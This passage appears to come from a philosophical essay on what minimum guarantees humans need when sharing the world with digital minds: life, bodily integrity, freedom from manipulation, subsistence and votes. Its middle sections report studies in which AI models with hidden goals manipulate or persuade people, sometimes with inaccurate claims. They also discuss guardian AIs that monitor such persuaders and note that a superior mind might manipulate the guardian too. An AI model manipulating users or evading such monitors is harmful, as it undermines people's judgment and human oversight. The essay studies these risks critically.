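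In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning quick development followed by a possible pause before full deployment, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In *optimal timing for superintelligence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The respondent accepted this and defended the focus on existing people as one voice in a "moral parliament", which gives weight to several moral views. That is a reasonable use for the calculation, but one moral view among several shouldn't be enough to justify risking the whole species.

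### How much life to guarantee

The ban on killing requires fewer resources than any other part of an individual guarantee, and there is no reason for it to expire. If medicine keeps someone alive for 900 years, killing them to free up energy is as much a violation as killing a child.

Rescuing people takes more resources than refraining from killing them. The guarantee should at least cover a man on a ventilator, since it would be odd to protect him from poison but not from someone unplugging the machine. It also needs a limit on the resources it can require, and that limit shouldn't depend on who else wants them.

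Life extension could remove any natural limit on human lifespan. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, the energy that keeps a person alive for another 40 years could give digital minds 4,800 years of life. Over 1,400 years, it could give them 168,000. It would be hard to argue that a claim to so much energy should never be traded off against other claims, especially if digital minds had equal or higher moral status.

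One response is to guarantee only a normal lifespan. Bostrom discusses a "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. He rejects it because people may be judging old age by the illness and loneliness that often come with it. Even with those problems, many old people value their remaining time. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

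The related "fair innings" view, that people who would otherwise miss out on a normal lifespan should get priority, doesn't set a fixed limit either. Bostrom points out that if living to 500 became normal, a fair share would presumably rise to 500 years.

Bostrom is probably right that a long, healthy life wouldn't stop being valuable at seventy. But how much a person would benefit from more life doesn't settle how much others have to provide. It would be better to limit resources than age. Each human could have a fixed yearly share for as long as they live, enough for ordinary needs and medical care. They could spend it on treatments against aging, but they couldn't demand unlimited extra help.

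If digital minds had a cheap, effective treatment and withheld it so that humans would die sooner and use less energy, they would be leaving humans to die for others' benefit. The guarantee of life for each human being should forbid this, even if it doesn't entitle anyone to the most expensive treatments available.

### Whether survival requires a chance to have children

Humanity could continue even if most people had no chance to be parents. Machines might raise children from stored embryos, or the managers of a reserve might choose a few hundred couples and sterilize everyone else. Either arrangement would satisfy a guarantee that humanity will survive, but would deny people something that many consider central to their lives. The opportunity to have children therefore needs to be based on individual entitlements such as bodily integrity.

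Conversely, everyone could have the opportunity to have children and decline it, and humanity would die out. Knutsson notes that an individual's decision not to have children might seem obviously permissible, though childlessness on the scale needed for extinction may be unrealistic. If it did happen, a strict guarantee of the species' survival would require someone to produce children anyway, perhaps by pressuring people who didn't want them. It seems better to guarantee the opportunity and accept a small risk that nobody will take it.

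The opportunity to have children can't be unlimited if each new human also receives a guaranteed share of resources. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued and everyone lived 1,400 years, the human population would eventually reach around 180 billion. Keeping it at eight billion would mean fewer than six million births a year. Couples could still have two children on average, but they would have to spread the births over a very long lifetime, and for the first few centuries few people would die to make room for the children.

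Humans who want digital minds to restrict their copying would have to accept some limit on their own reproduction. It could be generous at first, since human populations grow slowly compared with software. But allowing each couple two children would mean little if they couldn't afford to raise them, or if most people who wanted a child had to wait until they were 600.

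## Bodily integrity and freedom from manipulation

In July 1978 Robert McFall, who had a rare bone marrow disease, asked the Pennsylvania Court of Common Pleas in Pittsburgh to make his cousin David Shimp give him marrow. McFall was likely to die without a transplant, and Shimp was the only suitable donor found. In *McFall v. Shimp*, the court called Shimp's refusal "morally indefensible" but would not order the transplant, or even further tests, and McFall died about two weeks later.

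The judge didn't weigh the two men's interests. If he had, McFall would have won easily, since his life was at stake and Shimp would have lost only some marrow, which grows back. Shimp's claim over his body therefore didn't depend on whose life was worth more. If McFall had been a super-patient, whose interests count for more than a human's, he would have had even more at stake, but the judge had already treated how much he had at stake as irrelevant.

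The opinion gives two grounds. The first is that the common law doesn't require anyone to rescue anyone else. Humans would be unwise to rely on this, because it would also let digital minds with plenty of electricity leave the man on the ventilator to die. The second is that the state may not force its way into one person's body to help another. This principle is much better suited to a floor, because it protects Shimp's marrow without excusing anybody from sharing food or power.

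A short opinion from a county court has little authority, and the judge mostly just asserted that the opposite rule "would know no limits". Governments have required vaccinations, and they have conscripted young men to fight, which is far more dangerous than donating marrow. Still, the judge's view is widely shared. Eyal (2009), in *Is the Body Special?*, observes that libertarians who support redistributive taxation and those who oppose it agree that the state must never redistribute body parts, short of a looming catastrophe.

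### Whether justice can require a kidney

Fabre (2006) argues in *Whose body is it anyway?* that if people have no right to withhold material resources from those who need them, they have no right to withhold their bodies either. A tax on wages takes the product of many hours of someone's work, perhaps to pay for a stranger's dialysis. It isn't obvious why the state may take that but not a spare kidney, which could free the stranger from dialysis.

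*Whose Body Is It Anyway?*, Gheaus's review of the book, sets out the limits of Fabre's proposal. The state could take an organ from a living person to save a life, but only if the loss didn't endanger the donor's own prospects of a flourishing life. Fabre would also require a year of civilian service from every able-bodied citizen, and would let hospitals use the organs of the dead unless the deceased had registered a conscientious objection. Under these rules, Shimp would probably have had to donate.

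Suppose a super-patient whose hardware includes living human cells will die without a graft. Fabre's limit still gives humans some protection, because it depends on how much the donor can bear to lose, not on the recipient's moral status. Nobody could take a human's heart, however high that status was. A super-beneficiary that was already flourishing couldn't demand marrow just because it would get a lot of pleasure from it.

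But everything above the limit would be available. Since marrow grows back, a healthy human might have to donate every few months for life if enough digital minds needed it. Somebody would also have to decide how much a human can lose and still flourish, and would face strong pressure to set the limit low.

According to Fabre's *Against Body Exceptionalism*, Eyal's main criticism of her is that forcibly extracting organs undermines people's opportunities for self-respect. People usually see an intrusion into the body as utterly disrespectful. This may explain why taking a kidney is worse than taking the price of one, but the argument relies on attitudes that could change. If people came to see donating organs to superior minds as an honor, Eyal's argument would no longer protect those who refused.

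A better argument for humans is that the demands on one person's body shouldn't grow with the number or status of the beings who need it. The simplest way to guarantee this is to forbid taking body parts from living people without their consent. The drawback is that some beings will die, as McFall did, when a little marrow could have saved them.

Digital minds could claim the same right over their own hardware. But if every processor they used counted as part of their bodies, humans could never claim a share of the world's computing power. The right should therefore cover only the hardware a mind needs to keep running, not spare machines, which are more like a human's savings.

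### What counts as manipulation

Bodily integrity would forbid putting a chip in Shimp's brain to make him want to donate. But a digital mind might produce the same desire just by talking to him, which wouldn't intrude on his body. Protecting people against this requires a separate entitlement.

Suppose a digital mind wants a man to sell it his house. It could influence him in several ways:

- Rational persuasion. It shows him an accurate survey, which found that the foundations are failing, and leaves him to think about it.
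- Coercion. It threatens to cut off his electricity unless he signs.
- Deception. It shows him a forged survey.
- Manipulation without lies. It calls him late every night, when he is tired and lonely, until he signs because he is afraid of losing its company.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Coercion is different because it works by restricting a person's options, so a man who sells his house to keep the power on may still be reasoning perfectly well.

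The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses another view, that manipulation is hidden influence. This fits forged surveys but not nagging or guilt trips, which are easy to notice. The philosopher Robert Noggle instead treats manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. In the version given in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, these are the manipulator's ideals for that person. That would be a bad standard for dealings with superior minds, because a mind that sincerely thought humans ought to want to serve it could give them that desire without counting as a manipulator.

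*An Elusive Concept* (2025) suggests that perhaps no definition can capture manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues' definition is still good enough for a minimum guarantee, as long as the persuader doesn't decide what counts as good reasoning.

### What the law already forbids

Human rights law protects people's thoughts more strictly than almost anything else. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows some limits on religious practice but none on freedom of thought. As with torture, no benefit to others can justify a government forcing people to reveal what they think or using threats to change their beliefs.

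An absolute right against manipulation has to be fairly narrow. Parents, preachers and advertisers all change what people think, often by means that aren't purely rational, and a broad right would put all of them in the wrong. The right clearly covers forced indoctrination, but it is unclear whether it covers the late-night calls, because courts have seldom had to decide which kinds of influence go too far.

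The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation more directly. Article 5 forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also forbids systems that distort behavior by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

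Article 5's ban on manipulation is too weak to serve as a guaranteed minimum because it applies only when significant harm is likely. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the process of manipulation harms people by undermining their judgment, even if they end up no worse off. Article 5 covers harm to groups, but if a system manipulated a million voters, someone would still have to show that significant harm was likely. Showing that the voters hadn't made up their own minds wouldn't be enough. The weaknesses listed in the article also don't include being much less intelligent than the persuader.

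### How persuasive AI is now

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, which tested 19 AI models with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move agreement by 15.9 points compared with a control group, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

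Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, but the more persuasive systems tended to be less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 percent of the AI's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and skilled humans across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing, and could earn large bonuses. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly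 improve the debaters' results.

The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate information they heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

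AI can also persuade people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In the second, talking to an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. So people whose views are hard to change may still be easy to steer into acting on them.

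Obvious manipulation may not be the most effective kind of influence. Akbulut and colleagues studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India who considered questions about public policy, money or health. About two-thirds talked to a Google model with a hidden goal, and the rest read information cards. In the policy conversations, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3 percent of its replies when the researchers told it to, and in 8.8 percent when they didn't. But the extra manipulation didn't make the model significantly more persuasive on policy.

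These effects are large for such short conversations, but they fall far short of mind control. The researchers paid the participants, and most of the questions mattered much less to them than their own survival would. Most of the change also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from the contests with debaters and other skilled humans five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But someone with a digital companion might have a persuasive conversation every day for years, and the companion might be far more capable than the models in these experiments.

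### Why votes and consent depend on it

Suppose a human community is voting on whether to hand its power grid to digital minds, with 45 percent in favor and 55 percent against. In the contests with skilled human persuaders, 48 percent of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. If one opponent in five had an equally effective conversation just before the vote, 5.3 percent of the electorate would switch sides and the proposal would pass with 50.3 percent. People would probably be harder to persuade about giving up their power grid than about some policy. But the example shows how a persuader could decide a close vote by reaching a small minority, without taking away anyone's right to vote.

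Consent has the same weakness. Shimp could have agreed to donate his marrow, so the rule that protected him depended on his ability to refuse. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid. If it didn't, a mind that wanted human marrow could get it legally by manipulating people into volunteering.

Manipulation can also be harder to put right than other violations. People who lose their food know they are hungry and want it back, but Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone whose motives have changed may not want to change them back, because the new motives give them reason to resist.

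Freedom from manipulation matters most for entitlements that people exercise through their own decisions, such as voting, refusing medical treatment and complaining about abuses. It does less to protect the right to life, because a mind that wants to kill humans can do so without manipulating them.

### Telling a good argument from manipulation

A skeptic might say that no line separates persuasion from manipulation. Every way of presenting the facts favors some conclusion, and a very good argument changes people's minds just as a trick does. If superior minds have better arguments than humans, a ban on manipulation could stop humans from learning the truth.

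The fact that people can't avoid influencing each other in ways that aren't fully rational doesn't make every such influence acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

One useful test for manipulation is whether an influence would still work if the person understood it. A man who knows that a digital mind wants his house still has good reason to worry if an accurate survey finds problems with it, but he might stop answering the digital mind's late-night calls if he knew what they were for.

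Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested whether a short warning would make people harder to persuade. All 3,208 American participants talked to an AI that was trying to change their political views. Some first read that people can instruct such systems to persuade, and that the systems may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent without significantly reducing general trust in AI. This suggests that much of the persuasion worked only because people weren't thinking about how the AI might be trying to influence them. But the warning could also have led them to dismiss some good arguments, and some forms of manipulation, such as guilt trips, can work even on people who recognize them.

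*DeliberationBench* (2026) judges an AI's influence by where people's views end up. In an experiment with six AI models and twelve topics, it compares how people's views changed after talking to a model with how they changed in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens discussed the same proposals with balanced information. If both move opinion in the same direction, the AI's influence is probably fairly benign. This is a sensible check on ordinary political topics, but a superior mind could fail it by making a good argument that no human had thought of. It could also pass by tricking people into views they would have reached anyway.

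Some attempts to influence people will always be impossible to classify as persuasion or manipulation, but the law doesn't have to classify them all. It could ban clear abuses, such as forged evidence, and regulate the conditions under which people hear everything else, for example by limiting how fast a persuader sends messages and requiring a waiting period before an important decision. Waiting would rarely weaken a good argument, since a good reason to sell a house will usually still be good a week later.

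The experiment that slowed the AI down gives this approach some support, because the AI lost its advantage over the debaters. But the slower AI also made only about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, so people may have heard fewer good reasons as well as faced less pressure.

### Limits on exposure and guardian AIs

Bostrom and Shulman suggest restricting the most extreme persuasive abilities until people have more precise defenses. They also suggest that humans deal with very persuasive systems through special interfaces or guardian AIs, which could help evaluate other AIs' arguments.

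One advantage of limits on exposure is that humans can check them. An inspector can count how many messages a system sends without understanding its arguments or trusting another AI. The main objection is that digital minds may have a right to free speech. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, argues that words no person chose are a product, not protected speech. That argument wouldn't apply to a digital mind that was a person and chose its own words.

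Schneier's other argument would still apply. The case for free speech depends on the assumption that speaking takes effort and attention is plentiful, but a system that can write millions of tailored political messages an hour makes speaking easy and attention scarce. Bostrom and Shulman compare limits on such systems to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the speech of billionaires without implying that billionaires aren't people.

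Even with limits on speed, humans would face persuaders as good as the best debaters, possibly millions of them. That is a reason to have guardians too, and early tests are encouraging. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to make decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, with advice from an AI. When the adviser had a hidden goal, it succeeded 65.4 percent of the time. This fell to 30.4 percent when a second AI watched the conversation and privately warned the user about possible manipulation.

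The guardian in this experiment was a weaker model than the adviser, which matters because humans may need protection from minds more capable than any guardian they can build or understand. But both were commercial models released within about a year of each other, and the gap between them is probably tiny compared with the gap between a guardian and a superior mind. Such a mind might manipulate the guardian as well.

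A guardian also influences the people it protects. When advisers were honest, users were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision if the guardian was present. In the investment task, it sometimes treated honest advice to maximize expected returns as possible manipulation. It also encouraged some users' existing wish to avoid the worst outcome, though nobody had designed it to make investors more cautious.

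People may also come to depend on their guardians. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested an animated dog that watches a user's conversations with an AI and warns of manipulative tactics. In an experiment with 150 people, immediate warnings reduced the rate of following manipulative recommendations from 71.7 to 53.7 percent. But 80 percent of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, and the warnings didn't significantly increase participants' awareness of manipulation, so they might have been just as vulnerable as before without the dog.

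Whoever controlled a trusted guardian could therefore have more influence than the persuaders it guards against. Bostrom and Shulman note that humans may find it hard to verify that an AI is trustworthy even when it is, especially if it is capable of sophisticated strategy. Ordinary people might have to rely on experts they trust to check it.

Some designs would make this dependence less dangerous. A guardian could point out suspicious tactics without recommending a decision or blocking messages. It could run on the user's computer, using a model that outsiders can inspect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a model with downloadable weights partly to make this possible. People could also consult several guardians from competing developers, though this would help little if the guardians were all copies of the same digital mind.

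## Subsistence: bare survival or a flourishing life

Digital minds would lose little by leaving human bodies and minds alone, but feeding and housing humans takes land and energy that digital minds could use themselves. A guarantee of subsistence therefore has to specify an amount, which could be anything from a daily food ration to whatever a person needs to live very well.

### What it means to have enough

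Some philosophers think justice requires everyone to have enough, even if some have far more than others. They call this view sufficientarianism, and the level at which a person has enough the sufficiency threshold. Harry Frankfurt defended the view in a 1987 article, *Equality as a Moral Ideal*. He imagined ten people who each need five units of some resource to live, with only forty units available. Equal shares of four units would kill all ten, whereas giving five units to each of eight people would save those eight.

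Shulman and Bostrom's basic income goes wrong in the same way, since the humans starve on an equal payment.

But digital minds could also use Frankfurt's example against humans. If the goal is for as many individuals as possible to have enough, resources go first to those who need the least, and a digital mind may need much less energy than a human. *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields 2012) lists Frankfurt among the advocates of this "headcount" version of the view. A guaranteed minimum for humans therefore has to promise each person enough, even if others could live on the same resources.

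Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, asks whether some fine wine should go to ten rich people or to ten thousand who are richer still. He sees no reason to favor the ten just because they are worse off, since everyone is doing very well. In his view, people have a special claim only if they are badly off enough for an impartial observer to feel compassion for them. Any nontrivial benefit to someone below that threshold takes absolute priority over benefits to those above it.

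Crisp also considers whether the threshold would rise if the universe contained trillions of beings with far better lives than anyone on Earth. His intuition is that eighty years of high-quality life is enough "for any being". If so, a super-beneficiary that had already had such a life would have no special claim to more, however much it would enjoy it. A mind running a thousand times as fast as a human would get eighty years of experience in about a month, but each new copy of it would need another month of computing.

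Crisp's threshold can also give much simpler minds priority over humans. In one of his examples, a thousand humans in considerable pain have a welfare level of 6, a contented dog has a level of 3, and the threshold is 5. Because only the dog is below the threshold, giving it better biscuits takes priority over relieving the humans' pain, a result Crisp is prepared to take seriously. Billions of contented but simple digital minds could get the same priority. Crisp discusses an alternative, based on McMahan's work, that judges each being by a standard suited to its own capacities. By that standard the dog would be doing fine, but a super-beneficiary living only as well as a happy human might count as deprived.

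### Which kind of sufficiency a floor needs

Paula Casal's 2007 article *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* separates two claims that sufficientarians often make together. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above a certain threshold. The negative thesis is that certain further requirements of justice, such as equality, don't apply above it. A government that accepted both would have to feed the hungry but could ignore the gap between the comfortable and the very rich.

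A floor needs only the positive thesis. The negative thesis denies that a super-beneficiary with a good life can demand more in the name of equality, but it doesn't stop anyone from giving the super-beneficiary more for other reasons. Crisp says utilitarianism is a plausible view above the threshold, and a utilitarian would give super-beneficiaries the entire surplus. If the negative thesis were true, humans with enough to eat would have no complaint about that.

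Shields replaces the negative thesis with the claim that the reasons for benefiting people change in kind once they have enough. Someone might give a starving man bread because he will die without it, but once he is warm and well fed, they would need a different reason, such as fairness, to give him a second coat. This claim suits a floor because it explains why the man's need for bread differs in kind from somebody else's wish for more pleasure, without implying that nothing matters once he has eaten. However, like strict priority for urgent needs, it doesn't settle conflicts between a human and a digital mind that both need something to survive.

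Giving absolute priority to everyone below the threshold would be a mistake. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, points out that rare diseases and accidents will always push some people below it. Society would have to spend everything it could spare on harder and harder cases, and nobody could consume more than the minimum. Digital minds could make this happen much faster, since every new copy might start below the threshold.

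Knight objects in *Enough Is Too Much* that absolute priority neglects other things that matter, including how many people benefit and whether someone is responsible for their own situation. His point about responsibility is a reason to make a mind that copies itself pay for its copies, although the copies didn't choose to exist.

A floor can avoid Widerquist's problem by guaranteeing each human a fixed amount, like the yearly share that would limit claims to life extension.

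### Four levels of subsistence

The lowest level is bare survival. Aid agencies plan for about 2,100 kilocalories per person per day, the same energy as a device running constantly at about 100 watts. Producing and cooking the food takes more energy than it contains. Total energy use averages roughly 2,300 watts per person worldwide and 9,000 in the United States.

The World Bank's international poverty line, $3 a day since June 2025, is a little above bare survival. It is in 2021 prices and adjusts for how much a dollar buys in each country. About a tenth of the world's people live below it.

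The next level is the minimum core in human rights law. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) lets governments achieve many of its rights gradually, as their resources allow. In General Comment No. 3 (1990), the UN committee that monitors the treaty said that every state must still provide at least "minimum essential levels" of each right. If a significant number of people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education, the committee presumes that the state is failing in its obligations. The state can cite a lack of resources, but it must show that it made every effort to put these needs first. In a 2000 comment on health, the committee went further and said that nothing can justify failing to meet the core obligations.

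Courts have been reluctant to quantify the minimum core. In *Mazibuko v. City of Johannesburg* (2009), residents of Soweto asked for 50 liters of free water per person per day, twice what the city's policy was meant to provide. South Africa's Constitutional Court refused to set an amount and left the decision to the government. Leaving it to the government may be reasonable when voters can replace that government, but it would be risky for humans if they were a small minority of the electorate.

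Germany's Constitutional Court has been stricter. In 2012 it ruled that benefits for asylum seekers, which had not risen since 1993, were plainly too low for a dignified life, and that the government could not set them below that minimum to discourage migration. This is close to an untradeable entitlement to subsistence, because the court didn't let a public goal outweigh it. The entitlement covers more than survival, since the German minimum includes some participation in social, cultural and political life.

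Axelsen and Nielsen (2015), in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, set a higher threshold. People have enough when they are free from "significant pressure against succeeding in central areas of human life", meaning pressure that would hold back any normal person. The central areas include health, housing, education, critical thought, respectful relationships and political freedom. As with Nussbaum's capabilities, having plenty in one area doesn't make up for too little in another.

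To show why contentment isn't enough, Axelsen and Nielsen compare two imaginary countries with equal welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has good opportunities in the central areas of life. In Squandaria, many people are unhealthy, uneducated or treated without respect, but they have fantastic opportunities to count blades of grass, which they love. Axelsen and Nielsen think Succeedia is clearly better. Their example matters more if digital minds can alter human desires, because a guarantee of contentment could then be met by making people love counting grass, which might be cheaper than providing schools and hospitals.

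The cost of guaranteeing freedom from severe pressure is harder to estimate than the cost of food. Axelsen and Nielsen point out that how much people need of some goods, such as status and political influence, depends on how much others have. A lawyer, for example, is much less useful if the other side has a far better one, whereas a house keeps out the cold whatever the neighbors own. Humans could therefore fall below this threshold just because digital minds became richer. Rules might fix some of these problems more cheaply than giving people money, for example by limiting how much either side can spend on a court case.

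The highest level is flourishing. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that everyone should have access to at least "a fantastically good life", including the option of becoming posthuman. They expect advanced technology to allow perfect health, extreme longevity and, for people who upload their minds to computers, much faster thought. This level has no obvious upper limit. An uploaded human who wanted to think a thousand times faster might use as much hardware as the digital minds that other humans worried about.

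### The three policies and what 0.01 percent buys

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources:

- Policy A gives everything to humans.
- Policy B gives everything to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C gives 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans.

They think Policy C, a compromise, would be almost as good as B for a utilitarian and at least 90 percent as good as A for humans. It therefore seems wise to make C more likely and both extremes less likely. This hedges against being wrong about morality and gives both sides a reason to cooperate.

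The 90 percent figure depends on how quickly extra wealth stops helping people. Suppose that, starting from the poverty line, each tenfold increase in wealth did people the same amount of good. Policy C gives humans a ten-thousandth as much as policy A, so it would leave them four tenfold increases behind. It would be 90 percent as good only if A gave them forty such increases, or 10<sup>40</sup> times the poverty line, and even the accessible universe probably doesn't contain that much wealth. So the estimate makes more sense if wealth beyond some point does humans almost no good. That is plausible for someone with one body and sixteen waking hours a day, but less so for someone who has uploaded their mind.

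The more urgent problem is that 0.01 percent is very little until the economy has grown enormously. World output is now about $21,000 per person a year, in the same prices as the poverty line. If humans shared 0.01 percent of it equally, each would get $2.10 a year. If the economy were 100 times as large, each would get $210 a year, or 58 cents a day, less than a fifth of the poverty line. The human share would equal today's entire output only after the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

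The table shows the growth that policy C would need to pay for four standards of living, assuming equal shares and a constant human population. The amounts used for each standard are only rough, because no one has set an official price for the minimum core, let alone for flourishing.

| Standard of living | Amount per person | Cost for everyone, as a share of today's output | Growth needed for 0.01 percent to cover it |
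|---|---|---|---|
| International poverty line, near survival | $3 a day | 5% | 520-fold |
| World Bank line for upper-middle-income countries, perhaps near the minimum core | $8.30 a day | 14% | 1,400-fold |
| Typical poverty line in a rich country, perhaps near freedom from severe pressure | About $30 a day | 52% | 5,200-fold |
| Average output in the United States, a start on flourishing | About $75,000 a year | 360% | 36,000-fold |

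At 3 percent growth a year, the economy would take about 210 years to grow 520-fold. If it doubled every year, it would take just over nine years. People can't wait even nine years for food, so policy C would be a disaster if it took effect at the start of the boom. But Shulman and Bostrom assume wealth "many orders of magnitude" above current totals, and in such a world their 0.01 percent could be generous.

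### A share of the world is not a floor

Bostrom and Shulman later suggested three minimum levels for humans, each with a weaker case than the one before. The first is the fantastically good life. The second is at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources for each person. The third is for humanity to control a significant fraction, such as 10 percent, of all accessible resources and wealth, broadly distributed.

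Giving each of eight billion people a quadrillionth would take 0.0008 percent of the total, less than a tenth of what policy C provides. Giving humanity ten percent would provide 12,500 quadrillionths per person. Even the smallest of these shares could be a vast fortune. If a billion trillion stars are within reach, a quadrillionth of them is about a million stars.

Someone could own a million stars and still starve, because most of them would be in galaxies that nobody could reach for millions of years, though the owner might be able to sell some for food. Bostrom and Shulman note that total utilitarianism values well-being equally wherever and whenever it occurs, so a digital mind with that view should gladly give up nearby resources for a large enough gain in a distant galaxy. A digital mind worried about paying for its own electricity might refuse.

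Ten percent of the world's output would be much safer than 0.01 percent in the near term. Even with no growth, it would provide an average of $2,100 per person a year, nearly twice the poverty line. But an average above the poverty line doesn't ensure that everyone has enough. Humans now have all of the world's output, as they would under policy A, and roughly 800 million of them still live on less than $3 a day.

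A guaranteed share rises and falls with the economy, and it leaves open which humans receive it. Bostrom and Shulman think even past generations might deserve more than 1 percent of humanity's allocation, perhaps in the form of having their wishes carried out. A floor guarantees each person a set minimum, even in a bad year, but it doesn't give anyone a part of future growth. For example, a generous floor set in 1800 might have guaranteed bread, coal and the medical care of the time, which included bloodletting.

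It would be safer to guarantee certain quantities of food, water, energy and medical care than a sum of money. If digital minds bid up the price of farmland, $3 might no longer buy a day's food, however much computing it bought.

A subsistence guarantee also has to last. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars and expropriations continue at their usual rate, but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. Someone who received their share as a single payment could lose all of it in the first upheaval. A continuing duty to keep people fed would still apply afterwards, but only people who survived the upheaval could enforce it.

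Humans should probably ask for both bare survival and a flourishing life, with survival coming first. After 100-fold growth, keeping everyone at $3 a day would take 0.05 percent of output. That is five times the share policy C gives humans, but it would still leave super-beneficiaries with 99.95 percent. A utilitarian who accepted policy C to hedge against moral error would have little reason to object to the larger share.

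### How high to set the floor

A low guaranteed minimum is easy to defend. If humans asked for only $3 a day each, few digital minds could call that greedy. But people living on that amount would be poorer than nine-tenths of humanity is now. They would also be easy to exploit, since someone with nothing to spare can hardly refuse a company that offers more food in exchange for their vote.

A floor of $30 a day would give people much more power to refuse, but it would cost ten times as much. If energy use rose in proportion, it would displace ten times as many digital minds, some of which might die as a result. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favor erasing obsolete digital minds and running newer ones on the same hardware, so there could be huge numbers of mature minds with very short lives. It would be hard to tell one of them that it had to be deleted so that a human could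 have a warmer house.

One possible reply is that societies already support people and animals whose needs are expensive. Shulman and Bostrom's examples are the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The elderly and the disabled are the best precedents for a guaranteed minimum, because most people think they are entitled to support even if the money would do more good elsewhere. Support for rhinos and royals depends more on people continuing to like them. But even the better precedents support a claim to necessities much more strongly than a claim to comfort, because few people would let a healthy stranger die to pay for a pensioner's central heating.

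Humans might also find allies among digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that wages could fall too low for either humans or obsolete digital minds to survive on. The digital minds would then have their own reasons to want a guaranteed minimum, though they would presumably want it to cover them too.

It seems best to make the minimum core untradeable, along with whatever else people need to be able to refuse a desperate bargain. This would guarantee more than a food ration, but probably wouldn't free people from every severe pressure. Humans could draw the rest from their share, and they would have to accept that that share might shrink if other minds were in serious need.

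With growth, a higher floor would take a much smaller share of output. In an economy 10,000 times as large, giving every human $30 a day would take about 0.005 percent of output, half of what policy C sets aside. If the human share came to $21,000 each and people divided it fairly evenly, nobody would need to choose between a decent life for humans and a good deal for everyone else.

But a small percentage can still be a large sacrifice. If the energy that keeps one human alive could instead keep many digital minds alive, that remains true however rich the world becomes. The dilemma disappears only if the digital minds already have enough, so that none would die without the energy humans use and it would otherwise go to extra pleasures or to creating new minds. Growth can't ensure this unless something also limits copying. A digital population that doubled every month, as in the basic income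 example, would be 10,000 times as large in less than fourteen months.

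## Political voice when humans are outnumbered

People can have all the food and energy they need and still have no say in the laws they live under. If 8 billion humans shared a government with 80 billion digital minds, and each mind had one vote, humans would have about 9 percent of the votes. Their share would fall to about 6.5 percent if human children still couldn't vote and digital minds could vote from the day they started running. Humans could lose every election even under the American Convention on Human Rights, which forbids governments to suspend the right to vote.

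Humans would lose the power to block constitutional amendments sooner. If amendments need two-thirds of the vote, humans voting together can block one only while there are fewer than 16 billion digital minds. A digital population that doubled every month would grow from 16 billion to 80 billion in about ten weeks.

The power of a 9 percent share depends on how the digital minds vote. If all humans vote the same way, they win whenever just over 45 percent of digital minds agree with them. If each digital mind decided independently, as if by tossing a coin, the 80 billion would split almost exactly in half, and a united human vote would settle every question. But if the digital minds were copies that all thought alike, human votes would never matter. Humans would then be a persistent minority, a group that repeatedly loses to the same majority.

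### How soon humans could be a minority

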